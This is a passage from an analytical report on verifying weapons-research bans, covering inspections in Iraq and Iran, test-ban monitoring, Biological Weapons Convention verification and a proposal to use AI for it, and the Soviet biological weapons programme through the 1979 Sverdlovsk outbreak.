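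A new UN commission inspected biological, chemical and missile sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected nuclear ones. Resolution 707 entitled them to immediate and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle. The Council also kept an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq disarmed. In October 1991, the Council approved plans for monitoring with no fixed end date, because Iraq's scientists could use their knowledge to start again.

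Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998. They returned in November 2002 and left again just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The Council lifted the restrictions in December 2010, almost twenty years after imposing them. No other case here gave foreign inspectors such broad rights in a country that still had its own government. Those rights followed a military defeat, and the Council needed sanctions and threats of force to uphold them.

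### Section T of the Iran nuclear agreement

Iran accepted a research ban without first losing a war, although it was under heavy sanctions. In July 2015 it concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Most of the agreement's limits covered uranium and nuclear plants, which inspectors could measure. The research ban was in Section T of the first annex, which covered work on designing a bomb.

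Section T prohibited "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices", as quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*. It also restricted specialised equipment for detonating and measuring explosions. Iran could use some of this equipment for other purposes if a commission of the agreement's parties approved, but the ban on modelling had no such exception.

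Section T went further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not expressly mention design studies. In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, a memo written with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Albright (2017) praised Section T for closing this gap but argued that nobody was properly checking compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had made at best a general statement about Section T in its latest quarterly report, and Iran had declared its military sites off limits.

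Part of the dispute was about legal authority. The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification* reports that Section T did not mention the agency and that Russia maintained the agency had no authority under it. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, told Reuters that its "tools are limited" in this area. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) answered that Section Q let inspectors demand access to any civilian or military site where they suspected a breach of the agreement. If Iran refused, the other parties could start a process that might end in renewed sanctions.

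Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* argued that the criticisms were exaggerated, though not baseless. It pointed out that the agreement lowered the burden of proving that Iran intended to build a weapon. Inspectors who found a computer model of a nuclear bomb would not have to show why someone had made it, because the agreement named that activity.

Knowing where to look was the harder problem. Olli Heinonen, a former senior official of the agency, told Congress in 2015 that several of the prohibited activities were "extremely difficult to verify" because they were not nuclear and left no easily visible sign, as the journalist Eliezer Sherman reported. Under Section Q, inspectors could request access only to a specific site, and Iran could delay the visit for up to 24 days. That might have been too little time to hide a large test chamber, but it was ample time to move a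 few computers or delete files.

The agreement's defenders had the better legal argument, since a right to visit any suspicious site would mean little if it excluded activities the agreement banned. The critics were right about computer modelling, which inspectors would probably find only with help from a defector or an intelligence service. The Institute for Science and International Security later accused Iran of breaking the modelling ban after 2016, but noted that such work is easy to disguise with cover stories. David Albright, the institute's president, co-wrote the 2017 memo, so the two documents are not independent assessments.

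The agreement has since collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom announced that they would restore UN sanctions (UN News, *Nuclear watchdog chief announces breakthrough on Iran monitoring*, 2025), and they declared the sanctions back in force that September. The restored measures include their own research ban, because Resolution 1737 of 2006 required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment work "including research and development". Iran, Russia and China reject the restoration as invalid.

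The agency lost access to Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them, and a second war began in February 2026. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle questions including inspections. Within about a week they were publicly disputing its meaning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the memorandum, but an Iranian diplomat said they could visit only after a final deal.

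In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The article describes the 2015 agreement as defunct. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister again ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. The agency still does not know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). If inspectors cannot account for that uranium, they are even less likely to find out what Iranian scientists are doing on their computers.

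### Banning the explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids its parties to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. It allows computer simulation and laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The United States has used both to check its ageing warheads since its last test in 1992.

India refused to sign partly because the treaty let the established nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories. The complaint has some force, because the treaty restricts a newcomer more than an experienced nuclear power. A computer model is more useful to a government that can compare it with past explosions, and the United States had carried out more than a thousand.

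Explosions are a practical thing to ban because outsiders can detect them without entering the country. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which are already operating. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and other instruments pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

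The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, roughly a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It can often detect smaller ones. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was probably below one kiloton, and the network was only partly built, but more than twenty seismic stations recorded the explosion. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive gas consistent with the test.

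Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear weapons explosion anywhere in the world, according to the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States used a bomb of an untested design on Hiroshima, so Floyd overstates his case when he argues that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it. A test ban makes it harder to develop advanced weapons with confidence, but a state that has never tested a bomb may still have one.

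The treaty also bans very small explosions, but these are harder to detect. Since 2019 the United States has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities at this level, and in late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing. Both deny it. The treaty would let international inspectors visit a suspected test site, but only once it takes effect.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, thirty years after its adoption. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. But it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed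 but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network is also short of money, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

Governments have nevertheless almost stopped testing. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 but fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. The treaty probably helped, because it turned a voluntary pause into a widely shared expectation and made secret tests riskier. But Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped before it opened for signature, and the largest nuclear powers had already learned much of what they needed from testing. The restraint now looks less secure, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

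### Access and the limits of a research ban

| Case | What the rule restricted | Outsiders' access |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | Making and importing certain arms, military activity at universities | Inspectors throughout Germany, none in the Soviet Union |
| Germany, 1946 | Military research and listed subjects | Occupation, licences and inspections |
| Japan, 1945 | Atomic research | Occupation |
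| Iraq, 1991 | Weapons research facilities, then nearly all nuclear activity | Inspections anywhere, backed by sanctions and threats of force |
| Iran, 2015 | Computer models of nuclear explosives and certain equipment | Visits on request to specific suspicious sites |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | Nuclear explosions | Sensors worldwide |

Governments that banned research by name either had unusual access to the country concerned or had trouble checking the ban. The occupying authorities in Germany and Japan could license laboratories and remove equipment because they governed both countries. Inspectors in Iraq formally had similar powers but needed constant outside pressure to use them. Iran kept much more control over its territory, so the ban on computer modelling was hard to verify.

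Few governments would voluntarily give foreigners the powers that the Allies held in Germany. The test-ban treaty avoids this problem because sensors in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion. Biological research has no comparable step, since a laboratory can grow a germ or alter its genes without producing anything detectable from abroad.

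## What verification can and cannot establish

Sensors abroad cannot detect biological research, so anyone checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention has to rely on governments' own reports, laboratory visits, samples, trade records and publications. This evidence is fairly good for checking whether a known site matches its description. It is much worse for establishing why people there do the work, and it reveals little about sites that nobody has found. Governments have studied these methods since 1992 and have twice opened talks on building a verification system from them, but the Convention still has no such system.

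### Declarations and confidence-building measures

A declaration is a government's own account of its relevant sites and activities. In August 2025 delegates to the Convention's working group largely agreed that any verification system would have to start with declarations, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Each government would collect the data and send them to an international body, which would evaluate them.

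Preparing a declaration is useful in itself, because a government has to find out which laboratories it has, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to share information. The declaration also commits the government to one version of the facts. If an inspector later found a production hall that the government had left out, the omission would itself break the rules and would be much easier to prove than a hostile purpose.

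A government can leave a secret biological weapons site out of its declaration, or declare it as a vaccine plant. If someone discovers the omission, officials can blame a clerical error or a badly worded form. This excuse is believable because honest governments do make such mistakes.

The Convention already has a mild form of declaration in its confidence-building measures, which the parties introduced in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They last revised the forms in 2011. According to CBW Events, 106 parties submitted returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, and 101 had done so by mid-August 2025.

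Many parties still submit no returns, but a missing return is weak evidence of anything. Bhutan told the working group that small states lack staff and money more than they lack the will. Asking for more detail would make the returns more informative but would probably reduce their number. The parties disagree on whether they are obliged to submit returns, and several want to settle the question by making them mandatory.

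Delegates agreed that the returns cannot be used to judge compliance, because they contain too little detail and were not designed for that purpose. They can also be incomplete. The American returns, for example, omitted the three secret biodefence projects.

### Visits and challenge inspections

On a routine visit, inspectors go to a declared site without accusing anyone. They can compare the buildings, equipment and staff with the declaration, read records and talk to the scientists. The prospect of a visit gives a government a reason to keep its declarations accurate, which CBW Events lists among the arguments for visits.

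Inspectors cannot reliably detect the diversion of biological agents by tracking quantities. At a chemical or nuclear plant, they can compare how much of a material goes in with how much comes out, and a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted it. Living organisms reproduce and die, so the quantity in a laboratory changes for innocent reasons, and a small unrecorded sample could later be grown into a large stock.

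A host who knows the date of a visit can remove evidence beforehand or do the weapons work elsewhere. Hosts can also give a medical or commercial explanation for almost any piece of equipment, as Soviet hosts did during British and American visits in 1991. A company may close a room to protect a trade secret, and inspectors cannot easily tell whether that is the real reason.

A challenge inspection starts from a suspicion, prompted for example by a defector's report, and can reach sites that the government never declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the party requesting one names the site and explains its concern. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection within twelve hours by a three-quarters majority. The host cannot veto it, but it can cover equipment, limit access to some rooms and take up to four and a half days to let the team into the site.

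No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the right has existed since 1997. A state making an accusation would have to reveal some of what it knows, and perhaps how it knows it. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it, and it might request an inspection in return.

Inspection delays matter more in biology than in chemistry because a laboratory can destroy its cultures and clean its rooms much faster than a government can dismantle a factory. Inspectors who find a clean, empty room learn little, since careful laboratories also clean their rooms. A host that obstructs inspectors looks guilty, but a government with legitimate military secrets might also obstruct them.

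### Samples, trade records and open sources

Inspectors can take samples from surfaces, equipment and waste, and a laboratory can identify the organisms in them and often tell which known strains they resemble. If the samples contain a germ that managers say they have never handled, the finding casts doubt on their account, but it may have an innocent explanation. Some dangerous germs occur naturally in soil or livestock, and others could be left over from diagnostic work or an old vaccine project. A negative result also proves little, because the inspectors may have sampled the wrong place or arrived after a cleaning.

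Even a perfect identification of a sample doesn't show why someone has it. A vial of botulinum toxin could belong to a clinic or a weapons project. Companies also dislike sampling because a sample might contain a strain that took them years to develop. Sampling is more useful after an alleged attack, when investigators find a germ whose presence nobody can explain. The UN Secretary-General already has a procedure for investigating such allegations, and delegates in 2025 agreed that any new system would need one too.

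Trade records can show that a buyer ordered more than its stated needs required, and UN inspectors in Iraq made good use of them. But the buyer can reply that it was planning to expand, was holding stock for resale or had misjudged its order. A careful cheat would avoid the question by making equipment domestically or buying it through intermediaries. Unusual orders are also getting harder to spot because many industries now use biological methods, so many that CBW Events considers the phrase "biotechnology industry" misleading.

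Open sources include scientific papers, satellite images, job advertisements and public contracts. An analyst might notice that a group of specialists has stopped publishing, or that a defence ministry is paying for an agricultural institute. But scientists also stop publishing because they retire, move into industry or fail to get results. Countries with a free press and public budgets also produce far more open-source evidence than closed ones, so an inspectorate that relied on it could collect the most information about the countries with the least to hide. In August 2025, some delegations objected to the use of open sources but did not say which kinds they meant.

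A government that is cheating can explain away almost any single finding, but it has more trouble keeping all its explanations consistent. Suppose a government declares a vaccine plant, and inspectors find that it has sold no vaccine, that its imports would supply a plant five times its size, and that its former employees describe work other than making vaccines. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but the plant is legitimate only if all of those explanations are true. Such contradictions are probably the best evidence inspectors can hope for, though other governments must still decide how much doubt to tolerate.

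### Why most alarms would be false

Violations are rare, which limits what even good inspectors can prove. Suppose governments declare 2,000 sites, 4 of which are breaking the Convention, and inspectors visit them all. If the inspectors flag 80 per cent of the violators and 5 per cent of the honest sites as suspicious, they will flag about 3 violators and about 100 honest sites. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates for biological inspections.

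| Illustrative figures | Violators | Honest sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 3.2 | 99.8 | 103 |
| Not flagged | 0.8 | 1,896.2 | 1,897 |

The inspectors flag about 103 sites, and only about 3 per cent of those are violators, even though a violator has an 80 per cent chance of being flagged. Honest sites outnumber violators by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the violators do.

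The inspections still provide useful evidence. Before the visit, each site had a 0.2 per cent chance of being in violation. A flag raises that roughly fifteenfold, to about 3 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.04 per cent. That could justify a second look at the flagged sites, but not sanctions against their governments.

On a second round of visits to the 103 sites, inspectors would tend to repeat their mistakes. A public health laboratory that looked suspicious the first time because it keeps rare pathogens behind locked doors would look just as suspicious the second time. A second round would help if the mistakes were independent of each other. Inspectors would then flag two or three violators and about five honest sites, so roughly a third of the sites flagged twice would be violators.

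Better information about where to look makes a larger difference. If an intelligence service could narrow the 2,000 sites to 20 that included all 4 violators, the same inspectors would flag 3.2 violators and 0.8 compliant sites, so 80 per cent of the flagged sites would be violators. This is the best argument for challenge inspections, but it also means that their success depends on information from someone other than the inspectors.

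No inspectorate could afford to visit 2,000 sites a year. An inspectorate that visited 100 of them at random each year would flag a violator about once every six years on average, and would flag about thirty honest sites over the same period.

The calculation leaves out undeclared sites. A government that does its weapons work at one of them could pass every inspection of the 2,000 declared sites, even if the inspectors never made a mistake.

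### What chemical inspectors count

Supporters of biological verification often point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have a good record with stockpiles. A state that joins must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then count the munitions and containers, seal the stores and watch the weapons being destroyed. They confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

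A declared stockpile is among the easiest things to inspect. The owner has already admitted to having it, it sits in containers, its quantity does not grow, and nobody can use it after it has been incinerated. Inspectors need only confirm the quantity and watch until all of it is destroyed, without assessing anyone's intentions.

Chemical weapons inspectors also check civilian industry, where there is no stockpile to destroy. Companies report their output of the listed chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors make a couple of hundred visits a year to some of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. They check that a plant's equipment and records match its declaration and that it is not making the most restricted chemicals. Biological inspectors would do similar work, but they could not account for the ingredients as chemists can.

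Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which inspectors confirmed were destroyed. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the government responsible. The inspectors had checked the declared weapons properly, but they had never been able to confirm that the declaration was complete.

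The chemical treaty does even less about research. A laboratory that makes very small amounts of the most restricted chemicals for research or medicine does not have to declare them, so routine inspectors have no reason to visit it. A chemist who studies a new poison that is not on any list may not have to report it either. The purpose rule still forbids both from working on a weapon, but routine inspectors would be unlikely to find out. The treaty's success is therefore good evidence that inspectors can verify the destruction of stocks, but almost none that they could verify a ban on research.

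### The twenty-one measures and the failed protocol

In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts to study verification as a purely scientific and technical question. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures. Some work from a distance, such as surveying publications, collecting data on transfers and taking satellite images. Others require access to a site, such as interviews, audits, sampling and continuous monitoring.

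The experts reported in September 1993 that some of the measures would help strengthen the Convention. They did not think any single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but they considered combinations of measures more promising. According to CBW Events, nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since, so the most complete official study predates much of modern genetics.

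The parties then created the Ad Hoc Group, which worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol, an optional additional treaty. In spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text that would have required parties to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some randomly selected declared sites, asked for clarification of doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected breaches. Its governing council would have had to vote to approve any investigation of a suspicious facility.

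On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the text and that further drafting could not repair it. He gave several reasons:

- The measures would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, because biological work is dual-use and a cheat could hide it or explain it away.
- They would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons.
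- Visits and declarations would put American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.
- The protocol could weaken export controls, which the United States considered one of its better defences against the spread of these weapons.

Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had expected certainty from it, but that declarations, visits and investigations would together have made cheating harder and more likely to fail. The alternative, they said, was a treaty with no checks. They added that the host would have controlled what visitors saw, and that the American chemical industry already underwent international inspections. Some also complained that the United States had helped weaken the text during the negotiations and then rejected it as too weak.

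The United States was largely right about detection. Random visits to declared sites would seldom have caught a violator, as the illustrative calculation shows, and a state could have kept its secret work off the list. But the protocol could still have helped. Its clarification procedure and investigations were meant for specific suspicions, where inspectors are much more effective, and a false declaration would have given other governments a clear breach to cite.

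The argument about secrets is harder to judge. A biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a single strain or the method for growing it, so a careless visit could harm it more than it would harm a maker of bulk chemicals. American drug companies had objected to random visits for years. The text gave hosts ways to protect such information, but a cheating host could also have used any restriction on the visitors.

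Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed the three secret American biodefence projects. Critics suspected that the government had opposed the protocol because it did not want to declare such projects. The timing and Mahley's stated concern about biodefence secrets make this plausible, but they do not prove that the projects were the deciding reason.

The other governments did not go ahead without the United States. At the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without agreement. The parties later settled for annual meetings to exchange views, and formal work on verification did not resume for two decades.

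### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists, who were used to American opposition. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the president spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

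The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, welcomed the announcement and said it had long supported using advanced technology to strengthen the Convention. Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment reported that Russia called the idea "brilliant". He argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) that AI would not solve the verification problem, but that governments should use the president's interest while it lasted.

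American officials said more in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event alongside the parties' annual meeting. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for the event, advertised AI as a possible aid to implementing, verifying and enforcing the Convention. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control. As The Trench recounts, he suggested that AI could:

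- improve the confidence-building measures and help governments to fill in the forms;
- flag research that might be a problem;
- help countries to monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and investigate who was behind it;
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

DiNanno also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. An NGO representative asked how officials would test such a system and keep people's trust in it, but the speakers avoided the question. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to the working group that month. The Trench concluded that there was no concrete plan behind the speech, and nothing officials had specified by then contradicts that.

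The United States and Germany held another event on 19 August 2026. According to UNODA, it covered practical near-term uses of AI and what might become possible once the models are more mature and more of the necessary data is available. UNODA's description mentions implementing the Convention but not verification. The officials have therefore become more specific about helping governments with their paperwork and laboratories, but have not said what an AI system would examine to decide whether a state was cheating, or who would run the system.

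AI could plausibly help with parts of verification. A model can process far more customs records and scientific papers, in many languages, than any team of analysts, and flag declarations that do not match them. This could narrow the list of suspect sites enough to make inspections worthwhile. But a system that screened more sites without wrongly flagging a smaller share of compliant ones would mostly produce more false alarms. Developers would also have few examples to train it on, because only a handful of secret biological programmes are known, and those that stayed secret are missing from the data.

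Governments would also have to trust an AI system used for verification. A government under suspicion would want to know who had trained it and on what data, and might reject an accusation that nobody could explain. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examines AI together with distributed ledgers, which are shared databases that make tampering easier to notice. It treats data integrity and human oversight as issues for every use of these tools. A ledger could show that nobody had altered a declaration after its submission, but not that the declaration was true.

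### The working group's draft report

The working group that the parties created in 2022 has taken up verification again, along with six other subjects, including scientific advice and help for poorer countries. Its draft report would set up a further group, open to all parties, to examine possible verification measures rather than return to the old protocol. The July 2025 version gave the new group the task of examining measures for building confidence in compliance and for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". The new group would meet for 20 days a year at an estimated cost of 600,000 dollars, about 30 per cent of the Convention's current annual budget. The verification measures themselves would cost far more.

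Progress on the text was slow at first. When the December 2025 session ended, delegates had only just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025). *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the share of the text with at least informal agreement rose from about 60 to 75 per cent at the next session, in February 2026. The group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned that what remained might be the hardest part.

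By the end of the August session the share had reached 93.5 per cent, but it does not measure how serious the remaining disagreements are. On the session's first day, several delegations declined to confirm paragraphs already agreed informally, and Meyer asked them what the informal talks had been for.

One disagreement is over whether verification measures must be legally binding. In February some parties wanted all of them to be binding, while others were willing to mix binding and voluntary measures. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and India asked for wording to say that any arrangement would apply equally to all parties. The delegates then agreed on almost all the list of topics for future verification talks, partly by borrowing language from Article I, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*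 (2026).

Other disputes could still block the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as deeply contested. Delegates also haven't settled whether the new bodies must take every decision by consensus, or how much power to give the parties' annual meeting. CBW Events reports that most delegations broadly support the draft, but that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

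Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, told the group in August that he was still optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The protocol bans only the use of such weapons, so it would suit investigations of alleged attacks better than checks on laboratories.

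The group's last session will be in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. If the delegates adopt the report there, it will go to the review conference in 2027. The parties would then have a forum to discuss verification, but no inspectors and no agreed list of sites to inspect.

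## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1973 to 1992

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Because it faced no inspections, it mainly had to prevent its own people from disclosing the programme. Leitenberg (1996) reports in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that most of the institutes that violated the treaty were founded after the signing, when the United States had already destroyed its stocks.

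### The decision to expand

Soviet military laboratories had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. By the late 1960s some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought that this work had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. But sometime between 1969 and 1971, around the time Nixon was closing the American programme, Soviet leaders decided to rebuild theirs around genetic engineering, then a new set of techniques for altering an organism's genes.

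Russia still keeps the documents on that decision secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision from memoirs, Russian journalism and interviews with former weapons scientists. None of the scientists had a high enough clearance to know what the leaders discussed, so any account of the leaders' motives is partly guesswork.

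Most of the scientists named the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as the main lobbyist. He was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology lagged well behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the leadership a memorandum modelled on an earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. The account of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected. He had heard about it from friends but never read it.

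General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the programme since 1954, probably made the military case. Zilinskas suggests that he promised weapons that no enemy had prepared to defend against, and warned that the United States would develop them if the Soviet Union did not. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists assumed that the weapons were meant for use against China.

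Soviet disbelief that the United States had given up biological weapons helped his case. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were due to become cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. American intelligence may have fed this disbelief by spreading false information in the late 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

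It is unclear how many senior officials believed this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had closed, and that they let others think otherwise. Arkady Shevchenko, then an adviser to the Soviet foreign minister, gave a simpler explanation after he defected. In a passage that Leitenberg quotes, he wrote that the minister wanted the treaty for propaganda and that the military told him to go ahead and sign, since without inspections "who would know anyway?" Defectors have reasons to embellish their accounts for their hosts, but Shevchenko published this in 1985, seven years before Russia admitted to the programme.

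These explanations are compatible. The leadership also seems to have made its decision before signing the Convention, so it probably never intended to comply.

### Biopreparat

In 1973 the Communist Party's Central Committee ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products but also ran a network of institutes that researched and developed biological weapons for the Ministry of Defence. A general headed Biopreparat, and Leitenberg found that its managers, about 150 in all, were officers on loan from the military's biological laboratories. Biopreparat built new institutes at Obolensk, near Moscow, and at Koltsovo in Siberia, where the Vector virus institute was based.

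Biopreparat also had a mobilisation department, which kept production equipment idle at ordinary biochemical plants so that the plants could start making weapons agents when ordered. The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had a stockpile, but a Russian general in charge of disarmament said in 1992 that it had never kept one because biological weapons do not last. The idle equipment would have reduced the need for a large permanent stock.

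The government classified the biological programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. Zilinskas attributes this to the Convention, which made the biological work illegal. Western and Russian officials told Leitenberg that perhaps a dozen officers on the General Staff knew about it. As late as the end of 1992, the Foreign Ministry claimed to know nothing of Biopreparat's operations, but this was untrue of its leaders. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, helped plan the concealment.

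The Soviet Union also lied to the other parties to the Convention. At the 1986 review conference its ambassador said that it had no biological weapons and did no research aimed at producing them. Its first confidence-building return, in October 1987, listed five laboratories under the Ministry of Defence. The wider network of nominally civilian institutes came to light only in 1989, through a later return and Pasechnik's defection.

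Estimates of the programme's size differ widely, and the highest come from former insiders and the historians who interviewed them. Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and that Biopreparat made up more than half of the programme (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). Leitenberg and Zilinskas later put the total at 65,000, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly fifty others under civilian cover. Leitenberg's 1996 paper collects several lower figures, including Russia's own.

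| Origin of the estimate | People | Sites | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian general, 1992 | 400 scientists | Not given | Research in Russia at the time |
| Russia's declaration, 1993 | At least 6,000 | 12 | Facilities that Russia listed |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1994 | 6,500 to 25,000 | 20 | Known or suspected weapons facilities |
| Russian press, in Leitenberg | 25,000, including 1,000 scientists | 18 institutes and 5 plants | Biopreparat |
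| Alibek | About 32,000 | 40 | Biopreparat |
| Issues in Science and Technology | Not given | About 55 | Whole programme |
| Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in Strategic Studies Quarterly | 65,000 | Not given | Whole programme |

The estimates differ in large part because they count different things. Many of Biopreparat's employees made ordinary medical products, and Leitenberg found no information on what share of its staff did weapons work. Alibek's figures imply a total below 64,000, close to the historians' 65,000. But the historians relied heavily on former Biopreparat staff, so the two estimates may not be independent. In 1996, before the highest estimates appeared, Leitenberg judged the programme at least ten times as large as the American one had been at its peak in the late 1960s.

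### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, more rarely, breathing in its spores. Reports of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980, and Soviet journals then blamed infected meat from livestock south of the city. American agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores accidentally released from a military laboratory.

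The meat explanation was believable. Anthrax had circulated among the region's livestock since before 1917, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. Officials in Sverdlovsk had acted as if they believed it, putting up posters about uninspected meat and burning such meat at road checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented detailed figures in the United States. They attributed 79 of 96 cases to eating meat and the other 17 to contact with animals, and said that 64 of the 79 had died.

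Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years, was among their listeners. He and three colleagues thought the physicians had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence. They could not collect it because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records and the Soviet authorities kept independent scientists out of the city. The Convention could not secure access either, since the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation.

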